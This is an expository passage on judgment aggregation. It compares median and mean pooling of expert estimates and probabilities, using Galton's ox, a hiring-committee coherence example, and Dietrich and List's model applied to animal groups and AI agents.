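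These are good reasons to use the median when members have a stake in the result or may make wild errors, but the case is weaker for honest and careful experts. If their estimates follow a bell curve around the truth, the average of 64 estimates is about as precise as the median of 100. Galton's ox is also an awkward example for the median, because he reported in a follow-up letter that the average guess was 1,197 pounds, only one pound from the true weight.

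Averaging has a further advantage for probabilities of connected propositions, because averages of coherent probabilities are always coherent and medians may not be. The hiring committee's median probabilities are 80% for p, 80% for q and 10% for p ∧ q, but the first two require a probability of at least 60% for p ∧ q. Dietrich and List say that their model also covers degrees of belief, so a general preference for the median is too broad. The median suits a panel that estimates a single quantity and fears that members will exaggerate, but a panel that needs coherent probabilities has a better reason to average.

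The best rule may also depend on who is estimating. Dietrich and List apply their model to animal groups that choose a travel direction or nest site, and mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as another use. They think consistency and manipulation matter mainly to human groups, while finding the truth matters to animals too. They suggest correcting for a known bias by replacing the median with another position in the ordered list of estimates, such as a lower one if members tend to guess too high.
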